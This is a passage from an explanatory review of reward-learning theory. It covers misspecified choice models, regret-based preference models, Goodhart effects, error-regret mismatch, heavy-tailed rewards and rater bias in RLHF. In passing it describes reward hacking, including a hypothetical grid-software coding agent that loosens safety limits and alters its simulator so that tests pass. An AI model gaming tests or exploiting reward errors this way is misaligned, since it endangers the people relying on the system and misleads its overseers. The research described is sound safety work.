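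Nobody has shown how few assumptions would be enough. Assuming that people usually do better than chance by their own standards rules out the second and third explanations of the cyclist, but not the first, in which everything she does is exactly what she wants. Economists assume this first explanation when they read welfare directly from revealed preferences. The Bradley–Terry formula comes close to it too, because it treats random variation as error and every consistent tendency as part of the raters' values. Ruling out the first explanation takes more specific assumptions about which tendencies are mistakes, and people agree less about those. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment on the Allais paradox in which participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

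### When the choice model is slightly wrong

An analyst has to assume some choice model, and it will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors the standard models can tolerate when data is unlimited. A model that assumes people always choose optimally tolerates none. If the analyst only needs to know which policies are best, the Boltzmann-rational model gives the right answer for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often, even if the exact frequencies don't follow the formula. If the analyst needs to rank all policies correctly, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β.

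The error-tolerance result for best policies is the more useful of these results for training an AI system. It covers any pattern of mistakes that leaves the best option the most popular, but not a judgment error that most raters share.

The 2023 theorems classify inferred values only as right or wrong, so they don't distinguish small errors from disastrous ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between two sets of values on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 when both sets rank all policies identically, and at about 0.5 the sets are almost unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if the analyst assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor (the weight a person gives to each further period of delay), the inferred values are not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the person's actual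 values. The same is true if the analyst is even slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead to.

A tiny error in the assumed discount factor can have such an effect. Suppose a person gains 950 units of value on arriving somewhere and loses 1,000 on leaving one period later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the loss is worth 950 at the time of arrival, so the visit has a net value of zero. Someone with that discount factor would behave as if neither the gain nor the loss existed, and an analyst who assumed 0.95 could never rule out the gain and loss by observing the person's behaviour. If the person's true discount factor is 0.96, the loss is worth 960 and the visit has a net value of −10. Multiplying the gain and the loss by a thousand would keep the net value at zero under the assumed discount factor but lower it to −10,000 under the true one. Estimates of how people discount the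 future vary widely, so errors much larger than 0.01 are likely.

Another theorem in the 2024 paper shows that if behaviour changes smoothly with values, as it does in the Boltzmann-rational model, people with almost opposite values can behave almost identically. A slight error in recording what someone does can then lead the analyst to infer nearly the opposite values. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the theorem's measure of distance between values ignores how strongly a person cares. It counts someone who very slightly prefers tea and someone who very slightly prefers coffee as opposites, though mistaking one for the other would do little harm to either.

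Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they begin with a worst case. They consider choices along a continuous range, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any set of observations and any assumed choice model, they construct a person who departs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, yet whose values the analyst infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person follows the model everywhere except at the exact actions the analyst observes. In one example, people with certain values are a billion times more likely than the model assumes to choose a number within a tiny interval, and the only observation falls inside it. Hong and colleagues regard such people as contrived and unlikely to turn up in practice.

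They then prove that the error stays bounded under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the numbers that describe a person's values vary, the log-probability of any given choice must rise to a single, definitely curved peak. Their illustration is that making chocolate more attractive never causes someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^{*}\|^{2}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{true choices}\,\|\,\text{assumed choices})\big]$$

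where θ* stands for the numbers that describe the true values, θ̂ for the analyst's estimate of them, and *c* for the minimum curvature. The KL divergence here measures how far the person's actual choices depart from those the model predicts. Halving it halves the limit on the squared error, so improving the choice model is always worthwhile.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results from a wrong discount factor, but for people who look far ahead, this limit can be too high to be useful even when the assumed factor is almost right. With four possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.990 and 0.989, the limit is about 73. By comparison, someone who always takes the same action diverges by 1.4 from a model that gives all four equal probability.

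Their simulations gave better results than guaranteed. In one set, a simulated person crossed a grid towards a goal, avoiding lava and sometimes stopping at a smaller reward on the way. This person was either short-sighted or overconfident about controlling where each move would lead. In another set, the person steered a spacecraft on to a landing pad while misjudging the power of its engines. In both, the inferred values were close to the true ones when the assumed choice model closely matched the person's behaviour, and became gradually less accurate as the match got worse.

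Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then changed the assumed choice model in steps from near-perfect play towards this imitation. As they did so, the estimate of where the players were trying to land improved, with no sudden failures.

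The two groups' conclusions differ largely because of what they let the analyst rule out in advance. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of values fits the observations best. In their tests the analyst estimates a single number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad, so huge gains and losses that cancel each other out can't arise. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate the assumption of a unique best fit, and that two sets of values can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. But they accept that restricting the possible values might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true values are still allowed.

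Reward models for chatbots fall between these cases. They have far more than one adjustable number, so many functions can fit the same comparisons. But the result about discount factors doesn't apply when raters judge single answers, because there is no sequence of steps to discount. It becomes relevant when the system acts over many steps and people judge parts of what it did.

### Simulated people with known mistakes

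Chan and colleagues measured separately how much harm comes from people's irrationality and how much from the analyst's failure to recognise it. They took the equation that a perfectly rational planner would use to value each situation and altered one part at a time. This produced eight kinds of irrational person, who either chose with Boltzmann noise, were too optimistic, overestimated their control over chance events, were short-sighted in one of several ways, felt losses more than gains, or cared only about the most intense moment of an experience.

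The simulated people moved around small, randomly generated worlds with ten situations and two possible actions in each. Each person's values were one of 64 possible combinations, and the analyst had to infer which one from at most 30 steps of behaviour. When the analyst knew exactly what kind of irrationality a person had and how strong it was, every kind except loss aversion, seven of the eight, could make values easier to infer than perfect rationality did. These seven helped only at some strengths, and many other strengths made inference harder.

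Fallible choices can reveal more about a person's values than rational ones, because a rational person often behaves the same way for many different values. Someone who always takes the better of two options shows which one they prefer but not by how much, whereas someone who chooses with Boltzmann noise reveals the size of the difference by how often they take the worse one. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and its driver had one of four possible sets of priorities. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their priorities. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed. After watching a driver who planned three steps ahead, the analyst typically gave the true priorities a probability of 50 per cent. For a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the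 figure was 25 per cent, the same as guessing at random.

Irrational behaviour can therefore still be good evidence about values. An analyst who knows the mistakes a bad driver tends to make can learn a lot about what the driver wants from the driver's choices.

Without that knowledge the results were much worse. When Chan and colleagues analysed the irrational people as if they were Boltzmann-rational, the inferred values were sometimes less accurate than the analyst's guess before seeing any behaviour. One simulated person was too short-sighted to take account of a large, distant reward and walked to a small one nearby. The Boltzmann-rational model could not represent short-sightedness, so the analyst would infer that the nearby reward was worth nearly as much as the distant one.

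The analyst did not need a perfect model to avoid such errors. In many cases it was enough to know the kind of bias, even if the model got its strength wrong. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also gave better results than assuming Boltzmann-rational choice. This supports the hope that modest assumptions can help a lot, but the researchers wrote the list of possible biases themselves, and a real person may have a bias that no one has listed.

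A person can also value the same thing in two conflicting ways. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, simulates a dieter whose choices combine a fast, impulsive system 1 with a slower, reflective system 2. A doughnut is worth 1 in system 1 and −1 in system 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 in system 1 and 1 in system 2. The dieter chooses the option with the highest system 2 value after subtracting the effort of self-control, which is ψ times the system 1 value they give up. When both snacks are available, the doughnut comes to −1 and the smoothie to 1 − ψ, so the dieter takes the doughnut if ψ is greater than 2.

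Peysakhovich set ψ at 5 and placed both snacks on a grid. From a distance, the dieter detoured around the doughnut to reach the smoothie, but when they started close to the doughnut, they ate it. Even with plentiful data and the correct discount factors, an analyst who assumed the dieter was rational concluded that they liked doughnuts, since nothing else would explain eating one. Fitting the correct two-system model showed that only system 1 favoured the doughnut, but one of the model's two variants gave the wrong answer when Peysakhovich applied it to people who followed the other.

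An assistant that relied on the rational interpretation would offer this person a doughnut rather than nothing. Peysakhovich concludes that such help can lower the person's welfare. The experiment did not simulate the assistant, but the conclusion follows from the inferred values, though only if system 2's values count as the person's own, as Peysakhovich assumes. That is a normative assumption of the kind the proofs require, and the dispute over Joe and the cake was about whether anyone is entitled to make it.

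### A choice model that predicts better and trains better

Better prediction can lead directly to better policies when it comes from a more accurate account of how people choose. The best evidence here concerns systems that act over many steps. Raters compare two short clips of behaviour, and developers usually assume that they add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose instead that raters prefer the clip that departs less from the best possible behaviour. They call this departure the clip's regret. When actions have predictable results, it is

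$$\text{regret} = V^{*}(\text{start}) - \big[\text{rewards in the clip} + V^{*}(\text{end})\big]$$

where *V*\* is the total reward still available from a given point to someone who acts perfectly from then on.

Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1 and the aim is to reach a goal. Two clips each start five steps from the goal and last two steps. In the first, the system walks towards the goal and ends three steps from it, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the second, it walks away from the goal and ends seven steps from it, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual choice model predicts that raters will split evenly. If regret replaces total reward in the same logistic formula, the model predicts that 98 per cent will prefer the first clip.

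The difference also affects what we can learn from comparisons. Knox and colleagues prove that if comparisons follow regret, an unlimited number of them identifies a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Comparisons of total reward don't guarantee this. For example, if each step before the goal has a reward of −1, adding 2 to every step's reward raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount and changes no comparison. But each step now has a reward of 1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal for ever.

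To find out how people actually choose, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a game in which a delivery van moved around a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each step cost an amount that depended on the road surface, while coins added a little money and roadblocks took a little away. After playing, the participants compared pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who had clearly not understood the game, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

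The regret model predicted these comparisons better. Its average loss on held-out data was 0.57, against 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing, which means that the typical probability each method gave to a participant's actual choice was 57, 54 and 50 per cent. The regret model also led to better policies, although its predictive advantage looks small. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards from about 18 to 90 comparisons and then computed the best policy for those rewards, the regret model produced near-optimal deliveries more often. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, but the regret model's were still slightly better in almost every case. The regret model also did better at every quantity of data in simulations of 100 other delivery maps, where each model learned from comparisons that followed its own assumptions.

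If anything, the comparison favoured the older model. Knox and colleagues collected part of the data specifically to help it, and without that part it produced policies worse than moving at random. They also designed the game so that people could easily spot bad behaviour but would struggle to find the best route, which violates the regret model's assumption that raters recognise optimal behaviour.

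This result is compatible with the negative ones because the regret model improved held-out accuracy by describing more accurately how people turn values into comparisons. The true values were already known, since Knox and colleagues had told the participants what everything was worth. A developer who keeps the usual choice model and fits a more flexible reward function may also improve held-out accuracy, but partly by recording people's mistakes as things they value.

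*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why training based on the usual choice model often works even if that model is wrong. Suppose raters judge by regret but the developer assumes that they add up rewards. The function that the developer fits is then an estimate of how much worse each action is than the best one available. It should be zero for the best action and negative for all others. Maximising the total of this function leads to the same best policies as maximising the true reward, even though the developer has misunderstood both how raters judge and what the function measures.

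They cancel exactly only if the estimate is exact. If the estimated total is slightly above zero for a series of steps that ends where it began, a system that maximises the total can keep raising its score by repeating those steps. Knox and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of taking the highest-scoring action at each step without adding up future scores.

The paper applies the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot as though the conversation ended with each answer, even when it will continue. If a score were a reward for one answer, this would ignore everything that came later. If raters judge by regret, the score already reflects how the answer affects the rest of the conversation, and the shortcut does no harm. The experiments don't show whether people who rate chatbots judge this way, because they used simulated comparisons in grid worlds.

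### What raters expect of the system

The regret model also assumes that raters imagine perfect behaviour after each clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters' choices depend on what they think the system is capable of. In its example, a car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. A rater who prefers it for that reason may teach an imperfect car to drive off the edge.

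Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace perfect behaviour in the regret formula with the behaviour the rater expects. They argue that raters should ideally judge each action by what the system can achieve after training on their comparisons, which may be well short of perfect. For a simple system that learns from consistent comparisons, they prove that if the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, this limit is a hundred times the misjudgement.

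They tested the idea on a seven-by-seven grid with a reward of 200 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 200 for falling off a cliff. The system sometimes moved at random, and simulated raters compared its routes using a correct or incorrect assumption about how often it did so. When the system moved at random 0, 30 or 50 per cent of the time, raters with the correct assumption produced the best policy, though the advantage was slight at 30 per cent. At 10 per cent, raters who wrongly assumed no randomness produced a better policy than those with the correct assumption, with an average return of 3.1 against 1.5.

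Dandekar and colleagues also ran an experiment with people. Participants watched pairs of driving clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, both legally. Beforehand, one group saw a video of the car driving well, another saw it drift between lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who saw the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who saw the good driving. The difference was statistically significant but small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

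A preference for the slower car can therefore reflect a strong concern for safety or a low opinion of the car, and a reward model fitted with the usual formula would treat both as a preference for slow driving. If the car later improved, only the concern for safety would still be a reason to drive slowly. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a system's limitations, or showing them its current behaviour periodically as they work. They did not train a car on the participants' comparisons, so it is unclear how much either measure would change the way it drives.

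## Proofs about optimising a model that is accurate on average

Even with well-informed raters and the right choice model, a reward model will score some answers wrongly. The harm depends less on how many answers it gets wrong than on which ones. Suppose a base policy gives one of three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Base probability | True quality | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
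| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Two different answers drawn at random from this policy are usually A and B, which the model ranks correctly. It is wrong only about C, the worst answer, which it ranks first. It ranks about 92 per cent of unequal pairs correctly.

The exact solution to the RLHF objective reweights these answers by e^(*r*/β), where β is again the weight of the KL penalty, so a larger value of 1/β means stronger optimisation:

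| 1/β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Mean score | Mean true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.918 | 0.014 | 0.068 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
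| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

At first, optimisation mostly moves probability from B to A, and quality rises. By the time 1/β reaches 30, B has almost no probability left. The model wrongly scores C above A, so further optimisation lowers quality while the mean score keeps rising. In the limit the policy always gives C, the worst answer, at a KL divergence of only 3.91, the natural logarithm of 1/0.02. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also treats RLHF as exponential reweighting and concludes that it can amplify the errors of a misaligned reward.

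The same happens with best-of-n sampling. Mean quality peaks at 0.84 with four draws and falls to 0.47 with a hundred, because a larger sample is more likely to contain C. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that a low rate of misranked pairs doesn't by itself guarantee a small loss of expected quality, since the rate doesn't measure how much worse the wrong choice is.

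They reach a more favourable result for win rate, the chance of beating a random answer from the base policy. If the model misranks few pairs and the developer chooses *n* well, best-of-n does about as well as any method of selecting from sampled answers can. In the example, the win rate peaks at 67 per cent with five draws and drops to 11 per cent with a hundred. The guarantee depends on choosing the right *n*, which the developer can't work out from the scores alone.

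### How low the average error has to be

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study when low error leads to low regret. They define error as the average gap between a model's scores and the true rewards on its training distribution, as a share of the true reward's range. They measure regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. When a model has low error but optimising it produces high regret, they call this an error–regret mismatch. They prove two results:

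- For any data distribution that gives every possible answer some probability, a low enough error guarantees low regret.
- For any fixed error, however low, some data distributions allow high regret.

These two results are compatible because the developer sets the required accuracy at different points. In the first, the developer starts with a data distribution and can then demand whatever accuracy that distribution requires. In the second, the developer fixes the accuracy in advance, and no level is strict enough for every distribution.

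The three answers show how coverage affects what a low average error guarantees. Suppose a second model's scores are meant to equal true quality. The smallest average error that puts C level with A comes from scoring A and B correctly and raising C from 0.4 to 0.9. That is an error of 0.5 on 2 per cent of the data, which adds 0.01 to the average. Any model with an average error below 0.01 must therefore rank A above C. If C made up only a millionth of the data, the threshold would be 0.0000005, and a model with an average error of 0.009 could rank C first.

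Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a general bound. With a single prompt and no later steps, it reduces to

$$\varepsilon < \frac{L}{\sqrt{2}}\,\min_y D(y)$$

where ε is the error, *L* is the regret the developer wants to stay below, and *D*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* in the data. The bound can't be improved by more than a factor of √2. For language models the rarest answer makes it useless. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can produce more than 10⁴⁵⁰ different strings of a hundred tokens, so the rarest must have a probability below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. No developer could test a reward model to that precision.

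High regret becomes possible whenever everything a bad policy does makes up less than a share ε of the data. Fluri's example is a chatbot that gives harmful answers with every space replaced by a cat emoji. Few training comparisons will contain such an answer, so a reward model can rate it highly with almost no effect on its average error. The developer could add examples, but a larger share for some answers leaves a smaller share for others. If there are more than a hundred bad policies whose answers don't overlap, the answers of at least one must make up less than 1 per cent of the data, so no data distribution is safe at an error of 1 per cent.

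A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an answer has base probability *p* and all the others have equal scores. The policy that exactly optimises the penalised objective gives this answer half the time if its score exceeds the others by about β log(1/*p*). If β is 0.1 and *p* is one in a million, a lead of 1.4 is enough. Making the answer a thousand times rarer raises the required lead only to 2.1, but cuts the answer's weight in the average error by a factor of a thousand. Fluri and colleagues prove that the mismatch can occur in RLHF with a KL penalty if, for every prompt, the base policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability. The favourable result also still holds, in that low enough error guarantees an improvement on the base policy unless that policy is already optimal for the penalised objective.

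These theorems concern the worst reward model consistent with a given error. They don't show how often training produces such a model. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes uses. The theorems also assume that training reaches the exact optimum. Shang and colleagues' result on unlikely answers indicates that an error about an answer the policy almost never produces may have little effect on a real training run.

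The mismatch is a form of extrapolation error, since the model is wrong where it has little data. The favourable theorem does not protect against judgment error. If developers measure error against raters' labels, the theorem guarantees low regret only by the raters' standard.

### When a few scores are enormous

Average error also doesn't show how large the biggest errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write an answer's score as its true quality plus an error, and study what happens when the error is heavy-tailed. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, so extreme values are less rare than they would be with an exponential tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

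They prove that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an average score as high as one likes at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction raises the probability of scoring above a threshold *t* to *c*/*t* and otherwise leaves the base policy's proportions alone. The average score then rises by roughly *c* or more, however high the threshold. The cost is about

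$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P_{\text{base}}(\text{score}>t)}$$

Suppose *c* = 10 and the base policy's score exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³, which is a heavy tail. With a threshold of 1,000, the new policy produces an extreme score 1 per cent of the time and the KL divergence is 0.15. With a threshold of a million, it does so once in 100,000 answers and the divergence is 0.0003. If that probability were e^(−*t*), which is a light tail, the divergence would be about 10 at both thresholds.

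The heavy-tailed policy has a much higher average score than the base policy, yet behaves like it 99,999 times in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is light-tailed, it can't rise appreciably at such a small divergence. This holds however error and quality are related.

The theorem proves that these policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with the usual objective, the score and the KL divergence both grow without limit, which could leave room for real improvement. They expect trouble if the developer instead holds the divergence at a fixed level, because a policy could then raise its average score by making rare errors more extreme and limit its divergence by giving up real quality.

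If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. For example, if quality and error are independent and follow the same normal distribution with a mean of zero, an answer that scores 10 has an expected quality of 5, because on average half of its score comes from error.

This result requires the model's errors to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example where quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model scores every answer correctly except those with a quality between −1 and 1, whose errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The errors are therefore light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But as the required score rises, nearly all the answers that reach it come from this middle range and have large errors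 in their favour, so the average quality of the selected answers levels off near 1.

The three-answer example has no tails, since no score exceeds 0.64. It fails because the model overrates the worst answer the most, relative to the other scores. Optimisation can therefore fail because of heavy tails or because the error is linked to quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the tail of the error can determine whether excessive optimisation is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that depend on the goal.

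To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers from a Llama chatbot. The researchers also searched for token strings that would score unusually high. A policy that used the best string they found 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average score, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results show no sign of the enormous rewards at low KL divergence that the theorem requires. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that the errors are independent of quality, and suggest that this dependence could explain the overoptimisation others have measured.

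You can't tell from a model's accuracy on comparisons whether its scores are heavy-tailed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to a power of up to ten and keeping their signs. This preserves the order of every pair, so the altered model has the same accuracy as the original. Best-of-n would also select the same answers, because it uses only the order, but a policy trained with a KL penalty can change greatly, because it depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

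Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more severely. For an order α above 1, it is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

In the numerical example with the tail of 1/*t*³, raising the threshold from 1,000 to a million reduces the KL divergence almost to zero but increases the Rényi divergence of order 2 from 11.5 to 18.4. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this Rényi divergence also limits the average score for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The score then can't be inflated without limit, but the remaining gain isn't guaranteed to be real.

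### Why optimisation can change direction

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why true reward can rise and then fall. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The average true reward and the average score are both weighted sums of these coordinates, so each increases steadily in its own fixed direction. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a flat-faced shape whose corners represent policies that never act at random.

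For the three answers, the polytope is a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same answer. Steepest ascent moves the policy in whichever direction raises the average score fastest. From the base policy, it lowers the probability of B and raises those of A and C until B's reaches zero. The policy then gives A 68.6 per cent of the time and C 31.4 per cent. Continuing in the same direction would make B's probability negative, so the policy follows the edge of the triangle towards C, which scores higher than A. Along this edge, true quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

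Quality doesn't change before the edge, because the directions of score and quality are perpendicular. By this measure the model's scores carry no useful information about quality, although the model ranks 92 per cent of pairs correctly. The angle weights all three answers equally, whereas accuracy weights them by how often the base policy produces them. Exponential reweighting did better at first because it multiplies probabilities, so a rare answer such as C gains little initially.

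If B's true quality were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the angle would be about 77 degrees. Quality would then rise from 0.694 to 0.743 on the way to the edge and fall to 0.4 along it, which is the pattern Goodhart's law describes. In general, if the starting policy lies inside the polytope, an angle below 90 degrees guarantees that true reward rises at first. At each new face, the policy has to change direction, and the new direction may reduce true reward. A reduction is less likely when the angle is small and more likely as optimisation continues.

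Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the pattern is in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew a true reward function at random and paired it with a series of substitutes that differed from it by increasing amounts. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for chatbots. It does show that the pattern can occur without a specially constructed case.

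They also derive a rule for when to stop optimising. If the developer knows that the angle is at most θ, optimisation is safe as long as the score gained per unit of distance is at least sin θ times the steepest possible gain. With the 77-degree angle, the rule would stop the policy at the edge of the triangle, just before quality begins to fall. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but reduced the reward by between 10 and 44 per cent on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than θ, which a developer with only raters' judgments could not rule out.

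### Optimising over a vast range of outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a much more capable system that knows how its environment works and always chooses the plan with the best expected score. The paper assumes that the score depends only on outcomes and that the designer fixes it in advance. Fitting a reward model to human comparisons of outcomes is one way to produce such a score.

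They define an outcome as catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between the performance of two kinds of system. The first acts without knowing anything about its environment or people's values, so it is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The second knows its environment but pursues an arbitrary goal, and it can do far more damage because it is competent enough to rearrange the world.

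One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score rewards fewer outages and success in simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when readings become dangerous, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so the code still passes the tests. The designer could forbid both actions, but would also have to anticipate every other way to raise the score that would make the grid less safe.

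Their main theorem gives the least information about true values that a score must contain if the system is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^{*};\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the information, in bits, that the score *r̂* carries about the true reward *r*\*. On the right, *V*† is the safety threshold, while *V̄* and *σ̄* are the mean and standard deviation of true reward when the system pursues the best arbitrary goal. Bern(*v*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *v*. A capable system could bring about each outcome with some probability, averaged over the environments it might face, and *p*att is the highest of these probabilities. If each outcome is rarely attainable, the score has to identify many safe outcomes so that at least one is attainable.

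Suppose the threshold is 0.5, *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 is 0.001 and *p*att is one in a billion. The KL term is then about 4 bits, and the score must contain at least 4 billion bits of information about true values. A comparison between two options supplies at most one bit, so a designer relying only on comparisons would need at least 4 billion of them. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger in practice. For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe score might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion that safe specification is impractical depends on these quantities, which nobody has measured.

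It also depends on how values are distributed. The theorem assumes that knowing the true reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of another, so the system can't generalise from examples. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little if similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. But human values probably also have regularities across groups, and a system that learned them could need much less information. Neither theorem covers a system that keeps asking people what they want as it learns about its environment.

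Limited optimisation can still help. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive amount of information, there is a score and a level of optimisation that improve on the best uninformed policy, provided that policies which look equally good beforehand sometimes differ in true value. The three-answer example is similar, since quality is highest at a moderate level of optimisation. The theorem doesn't give a way to find that level without measuring true quality.

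*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* derives its bound from explicit assumptions about how values and environments vary. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers only whether a dangerous objective could pass a given set of tests. It proves that catastrophe is possible for a wide class of such tests, but does not establish how probable it is. Estimating this would require a prior distribution over the objectives a system might have acquired. Assuming that simpler objectives are more likely is not enough, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. A useful estimate would need stronger assumptions about which objectives a training process is likely to produce.

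## Studies of preference labels and the errors fitted models learn

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the best predictor of human ratings must also predict the raters' systematic mistakes, so it will give inflated scores to answers that cause those mistakes. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about this argument, one participant asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. The other replies that errors are tolerable if they are small everywhere, but that ratings are sometimes extremely far from what people want. Researchers can test part of this dispute by identifying raters' mistakes and checking whether reward models copy, weaken or exaggerate them.

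### Random slips and persistent mistakes

Suppose each rater perceives an answer's quality with some random error, and the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons then ranks answers by their average perceived quality. An error that most raters share doesn't average out. If a confident tone adds half a point to everyone's impression of an answer, it also adds half a point to the average.

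Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' stress or distress during the work could produce errors that a fitted model learns. Suppose rested raters choose a soothing answer over a more useful one 40 per cent of the time, and exhausted raters do so 70 per cent of the time. If half the judgments come from exhausted raters, the soothing answer wins 55 per cent of comparisons, and the fitted model scores it higher. Strain that pushed judgments in random directions would act like ordinary noise. But raters who work under the same conditions may shift together, in which case checking whether they agree with one another would not reveal the problem.

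Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no results. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and much less comes from people who rank chatbot answers. Rater strain is a plausible source of bias, but nobody has yet shown that it affects reward models.

### Confident tone

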